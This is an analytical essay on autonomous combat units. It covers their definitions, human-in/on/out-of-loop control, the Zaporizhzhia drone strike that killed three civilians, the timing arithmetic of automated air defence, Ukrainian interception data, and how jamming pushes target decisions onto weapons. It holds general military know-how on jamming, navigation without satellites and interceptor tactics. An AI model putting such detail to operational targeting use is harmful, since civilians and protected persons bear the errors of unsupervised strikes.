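# Autonomous combat units in war: the case for meeting AI with AI, how the units fail, and how people oversee them

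## What an autonomous combat unit is

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. An autonomous combat unit is one such weapon, or a group of them with its sensors and command software, that an armed force has fielded to fight. Some of these weapons are decades old, such as the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Others are new and cheap, such as small drones that carry a camera, an explosive charge and a computer worth a few hundred dollars. The main military argument for them is that an enemy's automated weapons can attack too fast, or in too large a number, for people to deal with, so only automated weapons can stop them. To judge that argument, readers need some idea of what the machines do during an attack and what people do.

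Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where engaging a target means using force against it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses almost the same test and also describes how such weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. The weapon strikes when the measurements match a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing its users want to hit.

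None of this requires AI. A landmine fits the definition because its sensor is a pressure plate and its target profile is a weight. The ICRC therefore counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense leaves them out of its directive. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reported that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. An expert group in Geneva has since adopted a report that characterises them, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses that report.

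The target profile matters because someone who activates an autonomous weapon has described a kind of object, and does not know which example of it will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. Someone who fires a rifle, by contrast, has a particular person in view. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article on a drone attack that killed three civilians, that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

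### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: detecting an object, identifying it, choosing it as a target, attacking it and assessing the result. In an ordinary strike by a small drone in Ukraine, people do most of this work. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people to hit one target with one drone in *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. One person flies the drone, another watches the sensor feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander decides whether to attack.

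Software can take over each step. To detect objects, a program scans the video for shapes or heat that stand out from the background. To identify an object, target recognition software labels it as a tank, truck or bus, for example, usually with a score for how well the label fits. Choosing the target can then take a very short piece of code that triggers an attack if the label is on the list, the score is high enough and the object is inside the permitted area. Guidance software keeps the object in the middle of the picture and steers towards it. A drone that blows itself up also destroys its camera, so another sensor has to assess the damage.

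A Russian attack on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have worked this way almost entirely. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives the likely sequence. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. On the way, the drone could compare the ground below with stored images to stay on course. Near the station, its software looked for objects its developers had trained it to recognise, probably propane tanks, and steered for one. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone had no antenna for contacting an operator, so the Russians could not have called it off. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these are the first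 deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

The case that this drone was autonomous is strong, but it depends more than the headlines suggest on one piece of evidence, the recognition code on the drone's computer. The missing antenna would also fit a much simpler weapon that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes. The description of the code, like the rest of the account, comes from Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators, who belong to one side of the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computer modules in two other drones from the attack, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

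The example also shows that a weapon can be highly automated without counting as autonomous. The ICRC leaves out weapons that only navigate by themselves or only lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. Under the US Department of Defense directive, a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, and still be only "semi-autonomous", as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The definition does not depend on how much thought the operator puts into that decision.

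### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of human control uses the image of a decision loop with a person in some relation to it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile then homes in on it without help. A human is in the loop because the pilot chose the target, even though it may be impossible to recall the missile.

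With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a supervising person stops it. For example, a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. Unlike a machine with a human in the loop, it does not wait for approval, so the supervisor can prevent a mistaken attack only by noticing the mistake in time.

With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks and nobody can intervene. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Gerald Mako, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a reported Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly switched to a "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers with onboard AI and struck them. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine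 does not field such weapons.

These labels are less clear than they seem. Under the US directive, an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not enemy tanks in general. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. If they may, the human approval covers vehicles that nobody has identified since they scattered, and the weapon comes very close to selecting targets for itself.

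### The main kinds of unit

Close-in defences are the most established kind. They protect a ship, a base or a vehicle by shooting down missiles, shells or rockets in the last moments before impact. Related devices on armoured vehicles are called active protection systems. The ICRC, which is generally critical of autonomous weapons, says that most of them attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and that almost all have a human supervisor who can cancel the attack. Many of these weapons are stationary.

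A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy has done this on its own since the early 1990s. It detects enemy radar emissions and flies into their source, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But the category includes both autonomous and human-controlled weapons. Operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

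Drones that guide themselves over the last stretch to the target are now common in Ukraine, mainly because jamming tends to cut the pilot's radio link at that point. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone's software tracks it for the remaining distance. Because a person has chosen the target, neither the ICRC nor the Department of Defense would call such a drone an autonomous weapon. According to Meduza, this kind of guidance was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war before the Zaporizhzhia attack.

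The operator of a searching drone supplies an area and a description, and the software finds the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone is of this type, as is the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. Western developers are testing searching drones too. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn for it. How much is left to the software depends on the width of the area, the length of the search and the breadth of the description, and two drones with identical code can differ enormously in all three.

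Command software collects reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and people, combines them into one picture, keeps friendly aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in the Donbas. Ukraine now fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month, and Bondar and Mande think this effort would be unmanageable without Delta. The nearest American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026.

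### Whether the software is itself a weapon

Bondar and Mande argue that this kind of command software should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right. They start from the US definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human action, whatever it is made of. Command software meets this definition when it combines sensor reports, assigns targets and determines when and what to strike, because it selects the targets and engages them through the drones or guns it commands. People nevertheless picture the weapon as the object that flies. If testing and approval rules are based on that picture, they will cover the drone, which may only be carrying out an order, and miss the program that issued the order. Bondar and Mande therefore propose a definition that covers any agent able to select and engage targets, whether it sits in a munition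 or runs as the software directing one.

The logic is largely sound, since a swarm of simple drones under an autonomous commander is no less autonomous than a single clever drone. But the argument is partly about the future. Bondar and Mande write that the software will "soon" do this without an operator in the loop. While people still approve the attacks, Delta and Maven fail the paper's own test. The ICRC treats programs that only advise people as decision support and excludes them from its definition. The proposal's scope is also inconsistent. At one point it covers any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that sorts intelligence reports and selects no targets. The narrower version, limited to software that both selects and engages targets, is better, and it is the reason for including command software in the term "autonomous combat unit".

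In the same paper, Bondar and Mande write that, despite the marketing, "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on the drone itself. This seems inconsistent with the attacks described above. They think Russia has come closest, with the V2U, but a few pages later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

The two statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" means something more demanding than the official definition, which it probably does. Bondar and Mande have in mind a machine that, given a goal, plans a route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which became publicly known after their paper, does not meet that standard because people chose the gas station and programmed the course. If the Ukrainian findings are right, it does meet the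 functional definition, because it made the final selection. A weapon can therefore rely on people for much of its mission and still kill people whom nobody chose to attack.

### Why a capable weapon may still wait for permission

Users often don't let a weapon do everything it can. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. The drones are semi-autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's terms, though they can do more than their procedures allow.

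Armed forces make these weapons wait for a person's approval because the software may behave unexpectedly in surroundings its designers did not foresee, an enemy may hack or deceive it, and it may hit the wrong target. US policy also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the government has deliberately left flexible. Requiring approval is the simplest way to address these risks and comply with the policy.

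An armed force can also drop this restraint quickly. Changing a setting or updating software takes much less time than replacing a fleet of aircraft, which takes years. Mako points out that military institutions regulate, buy and maintain equipment on the assumption that it stays roughly the same, whereas a drone may gain a significant new ability a week after delivery. Outsiders also cannot see whether the restraint is in place. After a 2021 United Nations report on the civil war in Libya, analysts argued over whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked convoys and retreating fighters autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, intends a human operator to carry out the drone's strikes and disputes that it was fully autonomous. Examining the drone's capabilities could not settle the argument, which was about how somebody had used it on a particular day.

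### What the law asks of the people who use them

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any others. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian property, and sparing fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

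All three duties fall on people, not machines, and the ICRC objects to talk of weapons making "decisions" because a human always decides to launch. In the ICRC's reading, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must satisfy the law at that moment for every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it switches off. This is manageable for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea, because a missile in flight will still be a military object ten seconds later. It is harder for a propane tank, which is civilian property unless military use has changed its status, and a camera can't tell that from the tank's shape. It is harder still for people, since a soldier can surrender or fall wounded between a drone's launch and its arrival. The ICRC has a position to defend, as it wants a new treaty banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, but the difficulty is real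 whether or not one supports that ban.

Three questions need answers before anyone can say whether armed forces should counter automated weapons with their own. Is automated defence necessary, and against which attacks? How do these units fail when an enemy is trying to make them fail? When a unit attacks the wrong target, who would notice, and could they stop it before it attacked again?

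## Why fast and massed attacks are said to need automated defence

The military case for autonomous weapons begins with defence, where it is easiest to make. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Some attacks arrive so fast, or with so many weapons at once, that people cannot approve every shot needed to stop them. Soldiers speak of saturation when an attack has more weapons than the defence can deal with in the time available.
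2. An attacker may let its weapons strike without human approval, which speeds up its attacks further.
3. A defender who keeps human approval for every shot will stop fewer of the incoming weapons, and will lose.

The conclusion is that defenders need weapons that fire without waiting for a person.

American officers have argued for years that defending against massed drone attacks requires automation. In 2021 General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, doubted that a person could "make 100 individual engagement decisions" against a swarm of 100 drones. He then asked whether it is "even necessary to have a human in the loop" when the target is a machine, according to *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*, a report by AUSA, the Army's professional association. In *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, Major James Casey (2025), a tank officer in the Kansas Army National Guard,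 writes, "Engaging small, fast-moving drone swarms is a job for automation." He thinks that even a very good gunner would struggle to find, identify and hit dozens of independently moving drones. In September 2026 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an Air Force conference to assume that American formations "will be hunted by autonomous systems", according to Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*.

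A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, gives the fullest treatment of the premise about attackers who drop human approval. It argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting runs at human speed, however good the supporting software is. According to the article, an enemy who removes the person will be faster by orders of magnitude, and keeping full human control against such an enemy guarantees defeat.

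The word "guarantees" is too strong. The article's figures come from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. Drones and missiles take time to reach their targets, and a defender can use that time. The difficulty of air defence depends mainly on how many weapons are coming and how soon they will arrive. Removing human approval matters little, because it doesn't change how fast a missile flies once launched. Most of the long-range drones that Russia launches at Ukraine fly to coordinates that people chose beforehand, and they still strain the defence. Autonomy on the attacking side makes a difference mainly when it lets the attacker fly more drones than it has pilots for, or lets a group of drones change course together.

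### How much time the defender has

The sum is simple:

time available = detection distance / speed

Suppose 30 drones approach together at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of the propeller-driven Shahed drones that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. A radar detects them 3 kilometres away, so they arrive in 60 seconds. One operator who takes 10 seconds to look at each drone and approve a shot can approve shots at 6 in that time. Software that takes 1 second per drone could handle all 30 in 30 seconds.

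Three kilometres is a plausible detection distance for cheap equipment. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told reporters that a buyer might, for example, ask for a radar that costs at most $15,000 and senses small drones between one and four kilometres away (Vincent 2026, *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak*). The result depends heavily on the inputs, though, as these illustrative cases show.

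| Attack | Detection distance | Speed | Time available | Approvals by one operator at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone near the front, spotted by camera | 500 m | 22 m/s | about 22 s | 2 |
| Propeller-driven long-range drone | 3 km | 50 m/s | 60 s | 6 |
| Jet-powered long-range drone | 3 km | 150 m/s | 20 s | 2 |
| Anti-ship missile coming over the horizon | 25 km | 300 m/s | about 83 s | 8 |
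| The same missile, once a ship's close-in gun can reach it | 1.5 km | 300 m/s | 5 s | 0 |

A defender can gain time by detecting threats further away. Against the jet-powered drone, a radar that reaches 9 kilometres restores the full minute. But a warship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile beyond the horizon, and radar can reveal the position of troops near the front. Casey compares it to a spotlight, which other people can see from much further away than its user can see them. He wants units to rely on cameras, which keep them hidden because they emit nothing. Cameras also detect threats at shorter range, so troops who follow his advice will need faster decisions.

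### Other ways to stop thirty drones

It would be odd to staff an air defence with one operator for 30 drones, and five operators who each took 10 seconds per approval could approve all 30 shots in the minute. A single operator could also see 30 drones flying in from the enemy's side and approve an attack on the whole group. That one decision would take 10 seconds and leave the weapons 50 seconds to act. Murray allowed for something like this in remarks quoted in Warrior Maven's *Autonomous weapons may fire without humans but only on defense*: "A human may be required to make that first decision." He doubted, though, that anyone could keep up after that.

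Adding operators and approving targets as a group both have drawbacks. Five operators have to divide the targets among themselves, or two will shoot at the same drone while a third drone gets through. Casey stresses this difficulty, and a tank crew doesn't have five people to spare. Reporting one target on the Army's current battlefield computers takes a crew member minutes of typing and clicking. Approving a group works only if everything in it is hostile, and an attack that arrives from several directions over an hour needs a new approval each time. Still, advocates can't rely on the number of targets alone, because one approval may be easy where thirty would be impossible. Human approval becomes impossible only when the time available is shorter than a single approval plus the time the weapon needs to fire and hit. By that test, the 60-second raid leaves plenty of time, the jet-powered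 drones leave a little, and the missile in the last row of the table leaves none.

Shooting takes time too. A hypothetical gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres needs 3 seconds to destroy a drone. The propeller drones spend 30 seconds inside its range, so it can destroy at most 10 of them. Two more guns would raise that number, but software that decides in a thousandth of a second instead of a full second would not.

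Faster decisions can also save interceptors, the missiles or drones that a defender launches at incoming weapons. Interceptors often miss. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) reports a success rate of more than 60% per mission for its interceptor drones. At exactly 60%, a defender who sends one interceptor at each of the 30 drones will on average still have 12 drones coming. Sending two at each leaves about 5 but uses 60 interceptors. Firing 30, checking the result and then firing 12 more at the survivors also leaves about 5, but uses only 42. The defender needs time to check before firing again, which faster decisions can provide. This seems a better argument for automation than the one about approving 30 shots, because it holds even when there are plenty of operators.

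Michael Hiatt is chief technology officer of Epirus, a company that makes directed-energy weapons against drones. He told a panel in September 2026 that officers on the ground care less about the cost of each shot than about how many interceptors they have left, as Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'*. Hiatt has a commercial interest in saying this because his company's weapons need no interceptors, but events in Ukraine support his claim. Ukraine intercepted only 17% of Russian ballistic missiles in April 2026, down from an average of 37% in the first quarter. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation that publishes a monthly analysis of the air war, thinks this was probably because Patriot interceptors ran short after heavy use in the war with Iran. Patriot already has an automatic mode, but faster decisions would not have helped a battery that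 had run out of interceptors.

Attackers also send decoys. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, says their main purpose is to distract and exhaust the air defence. A machine that fires within a second at everything that looks like a drone will use up its ammunition on decoys faster than a slower human crew would. If software or a person can tell a decoy from an armed drone, taking a few seconds to check may be more useful than firing immediately.

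### How established automatic defences work

Armed forces have used automatic defences for decades where the time available is shortest. Phalanx, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, is a six-barrelled gun with two radars on the same mount. It works through these steps:

1. The search radar sweeps the surroundings of the ship.
2. The computer discards any object that is moving away, any that could not turn in time to hit the ship, and any whose speed lies outside limits that the crew can adjust.
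3. The second radar tracks what remains, and the gun fires about 75 rounds a second once the target is close enough.
4. The radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, so the computer can correct the aim while the gun is firing.
5. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops and the search continues.

The crew switches on Phalanx's automatic mode under the captain's authority, and a sailor can make the gun hold fire. Phalanx cannot check whether an aircraft is friendly, so whoever switches it on must know what else is flying nearby. The magazine holds around 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of firing.

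The US Army put the same gun on a trailer to protect bases in Iraq and Afghanistan, as part of a system called Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM). Separate radars detect a shell soon after launch, and a computer works out where it will land. If it is going to hit the base, sirens warn the people there and the gun fires. Rounds that miss explode in the air so that they don't fall on the neighbouring town. The operators worry most about friendly aircraft crossing the line of fire, and they can make the gun wait for their approval.

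Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, fires missiles instead of bullets and covers a much larger area. Its radar tracks a rocket, and the computer predicts within seconds where it will land. Officers mark the places worth protecting in advance, and the system doesn't fire at rockets heading for open ground. Soldiers normally supervise and approve the launches, although the system can reportedly run without them. Deciding when not to shoot is arguably the most useful part of the automation, because a battery has only some 60 to 80 interceptors ready and many rockets would land in fields.

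Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, gives a crew the most choice. Its radar follows hundreds of objects at once. Before a fight, the crew writes rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that identify threats by features such as speed, height, heading, position and whether the object answers an electronic request to identify itself. In the slower modes, the software proposes targets and people fire. In Auto-Special mode, the ship launches missiles at anything that matches the rules. The captain authorises that mode, and a crew member can block launches with a physical switch.

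So the captain approves descriptions of targets in advance, as users of any autonomous weapon do. This works tolerably well because the descriptions are physical, and hardly anything civilian flies towards a warship at 300 metres per second just above the waves. The descriptions are less reliable for weapons that can also shoot at crewed aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reports that Patriot batteries in automated mode mistakenly killed three American and British pilots in 2003.

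### What has worked against drones so far

Ukraine has faced more massed drone attacks than any other country. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation counted 7,503 Russian long-range drones in May 2026, an average of 242 a night, including 892 in the wave of 13 May. But a national total in the hundreds does not by itself mean that people have no time to respond. The 13 May wave lasted a night and the following day, and if spread evenly over 24 hours, it comes to about one drone every minute and a half across a very large country. Drones bunch together over cities, though, so local crews may well face something like the 30 drones in the example.

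Much of Ukraine's defence against drones consists of people flying cheap interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that crews steer into an attacking drone or blow up next to it. A Ukrainian Air Force commander told Romanenko (2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*) that these crews accounted for 30% of the Russian drones destroyed by late February 2026. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, put the share around Kyiv that month at above 70% (Ukrinform, *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*). By May he credited interceptor drones with most of the successes nationwide (Defence Blog, *Ukraine's small air defense network downs 3,500 drones in May*). Ukraine built 100,000 of these aircraft in a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council.

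Some interceptors use AI, such as those of the Merops system, which NATO showed at a live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025 (pictured in Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). The published Ukrainian counts show that a defence with many human crews can stop a very large number of drones. They do not show how much automation contributed, because they do not separate interceptors that steer themselves at the end of their flight from those that a pilot flies all the way.

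The share of aerial threats that Ukraine intercepts depends on what Russia sends. The official figures for June come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defense (2026), in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 90% of aerial threats*, and those for July from Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. For late autumn, Vivdych (2026) reports a weekly figure from the General Staff in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, and Fenbert (2026) reports a statement by the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

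| Period in 2026 | Target | Share stopped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Drones | 90% | Ukraine's Ministry of Defense |
| June | Ballistic missiles | 40% | Ukraine's Ministry of Defense |
| June | Other missiles | 89.4% | Ukraine's Ministry of Defense |
| July | Drones | 86.8% | Welsch |
| July | Ballistic missiles | 28% | Welsch |
| July | Cruise missiles | 68% | Welsch |
| One week in late November | Jet-powered drones | 77% | General Staff, in Vivdych |
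| One week in late November | Other drones | 91% | General Staff, in Vivdych |
| Early December | Jet-powered drones | 80% | Drapatyi, in Fenbert |

Nearly all of this data comes from the Ukrainian armed forces, who have reasons to report good results. The November figures are also not quite comparable, because "neutralised", the word used for the other drones, can include drones that jamming sent astray. The Institute for Science and International Security counted hits instead of interceptions for December 2025 and found that 886 of 5,131 Shaheds, or 17%, struck something. That is worse than the summer's record, but not drastically so.

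The drop in the interception rate in July is the best evidence in these numbers for the argument from speed. Russia had begun to replace propellers with jet engines. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, count about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. They find that the gap between drones launched and drones shot down began to widen at that point, after Ukraine had gained the upper hand in spring. Welsch estimates that the lower interception rate led to 160 additional hits in July. The newest common model, the Geran-4, flies about three times as fast as the older drone. In one week in late November, 255 jet-powered drones and about 70 others got through. The percentages imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jet-powered drones and 800 others that week. Drapatyi called the 20% that still get through "a bloody awful situation".

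Jet-powered drones may be getting through for reasons other than slow human approval. A faster drone leaves less time for every step, but it can also outrun an interceptor built to catch a propeller aircraft. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the shift to jets and say the country must now refine new interceptors, mass-produce them and build the infrastructure to use them. These are mostly engineering and manufacturing problems. The missile results also suggest that hardware limits the defence. SBS's *Ukraine pleads for interceptors after Russian missile attack kills at least 17* reports that Ukraine shot down 98 of 115 drones but none of more than 20 ballistic missiles in one attack on Kyiv. The government responded by asking for more interceptors.

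American evidence is thinner. Casey's automatic machine guns exist only as a proposal, which he illustrates with a fictional battle that the guns win in under two minutes. Ross's task force spent a month testing commercial counter-drone equipment at the Falcon Peak exercise in September 2026. The Pentagon had adopted common test standards earlier that year, so it can now compare products properly. The results go to the armed services and other federal agencies, but Vincent's report of the exercise contains no performance figures. The delay that most bothers the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, is much longer than 10 seconds. In a memo of 5 November 2026, he told officials to record any delayed or refused request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo is about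 permission to buy and field the equipment, and automatic firing would not shorten that delay.

### From shooting at objects to attacking people

Murray wanted the Army to discuss whether a machine may make the initial choice of which weapons to use against attacking small drones, and in what order, when destroying them involves no human life. In The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?*, he clearly leaves decisions that involve "another human life" to humans. He also told the 2021 conference that Breaking Defense covered that a human must be involved in any decision to use lethal force against a person.

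That last rule is not official Pentagon policy, and wasn't in 2021, though both outlets present it that way. The directive on autonomy in weapons asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Autonomous weapons normally need a review by senior officials before development and fielding, but the directive exempts those that defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people.

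There are good reasons to treat this case differently. An incoming missile will do harm within seconds if nobody acts, and it remains a lawful target throughout its flight. If the defence destroys a friendly drone by mistake, the loss is financial. The Cipher Brief's article stresses speed, but it also calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects, and it describes lethal strikes as the harder case. Limiting the defence to a bounded area also helps, because the people who switch on a gun at a base or on a ship can find out what else is in the air there.

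Even so, "no human life involved" can be wrong about a particular shot, because the target may be a crewed aircraft or bullets that miss may hit people beyond it. Casey wants machine guns to fire at drones that sometimes skim the ground, and a heavy machine-gun bullet can travel more than six kilometres. He recognises the danger to friendly troops, and in his story one gun does not fire because other tanks are in front of it. He also asks the Army to buy exploding ammunition for these guns that would work like C-RAM's, since it has none. In a village, the same gun would have to take account of the houses behind the drone, and a supervisor with two seconds to react would not be much of a safeguard.

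To extend the argument to attacks on people, its advocates would have to show much more. They would need a case in which waiting for approval would lead to deaths and defending against the incoming weapons themselves would not be enough. They would also need software that can tell which people the law protects in the place where it will operate. Murray mentioned an experimental target recognition program that was right about 98.8% of the time, whereas the Army used to accept 80% from young tank gunners. At that rate, the program would mislabel about 12 of every 1,000 objects. Such errors may waste ammunition when the program is defending a ship at sea, but on a street some of the 12 may be people it was illegal to attack.

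The argument from speed has a different weakness when applied to offensive use, because an attacker usually chooses when to strike and no incoming weapon sets the deadline. Some targets are fleeting, such as a rocket launcher that drives off after firing, and Caine is right that it helps to "decide first, and act first". But most of the time that armies can save is in steps of the kill chain other than human approval. At the Army's Project Convergence exercise in 2020, AI found possible targets in satellite images and passed them to the artillery in "tens of seconds" instead of the usual tens of minutes, and a person still approved every order to fire. If the old process took 20 minutes and the new one takes 40 seconds, including 10 for approval, removing the person would save 10 of the original 1,200 seconds. It would also remove the only check on whether the target is what the software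 says it is. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics already thought that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

In practice, automated defence can easily extend to offensive use. The remote-controlled guns that Casey wants to automate were built to shoot at people and vehicles, and they would still be used for that between drone attacks. With suitable recognition software, letting them fire at soldiers without approval might take little more than adding labels to the list of permitted targets. The time calculation does not support that step, because infantry crossing 500 metres of open ground at 2 metres per second need more than four minutes, which is enough for a gunner to look at them one by one.

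## How jamming moves the decision onto the weapon

Besides speed, the other military reason for autonomy is that people lose radio contact with their drones. A remotely flown drone needs a link that carries its video to the pilot and the pilot's commands back. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande call this link "the tether" and consider it a critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Most drones that lose the link fall out of the sky or drift off course.

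Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers to explain what cuts the link in an earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Russian troops put portable jammers around valuable equipment, and each one drowns out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings also block the signal, as does the curvature of the Earth if the drone is far away or flying low.

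In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 250 metres from a jammer that transmits with the same power on the same frequency. The jammer's signal reaches the drone (10,000 / 250)² = 1,600 times as strong as the pilot's. Real radios can partly resist jamming, for example by hopping between frequencies, but this gets harder as the drone approaches a protected target. Terrain is also more likely to block the pilot's signal as the drone dives. Pilots therefore tend to lose contact in the last seconds of an attack, when they would otherwise be checking the target or breaking off.

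When jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone, software can navigate, keep tracking a target the pilot has chosen, or find a target itself. People give up fairly little control by letting software navigate, but if it finds the target, they no longer choose what the drone attacks.

### Navigating without a pilot

A drone that cannot use satellite navigation can find its way by camera, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images, as the Zaporizhzhia drone could. Between matches, the software can track how the ground shifts from one video frame to the next and use this to estimate how far the drone has moved. Skydio, an American manufacturer, could at first use frame-by-frame navigation only below 30 metres, because the ground seen from higher up offered too few features to track. It later raised the limit to 300 metres.

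Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Planners often give them routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. When Bondar wrote her study, people still mostly flew the final approach of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. An operator told her that he received a 15-to-20-page plan before each mission. In this arrangement people still choose the target and the software takes over only the steering, but people lose the chance to notice that the drone has gone off course or to call it back.

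A simpler method keeps the drone on course until it leaves the jammed zone and the pilot can take over again. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction when jamming starts.

### Holding a target that a person has chosen

Cruise control is not enough for the final approach, so crews use last-stretch guidance. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse near the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jamming had stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa and his navigator compared the video with a digital map, agreed on the building and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. It is unclear whether anyone was inside.

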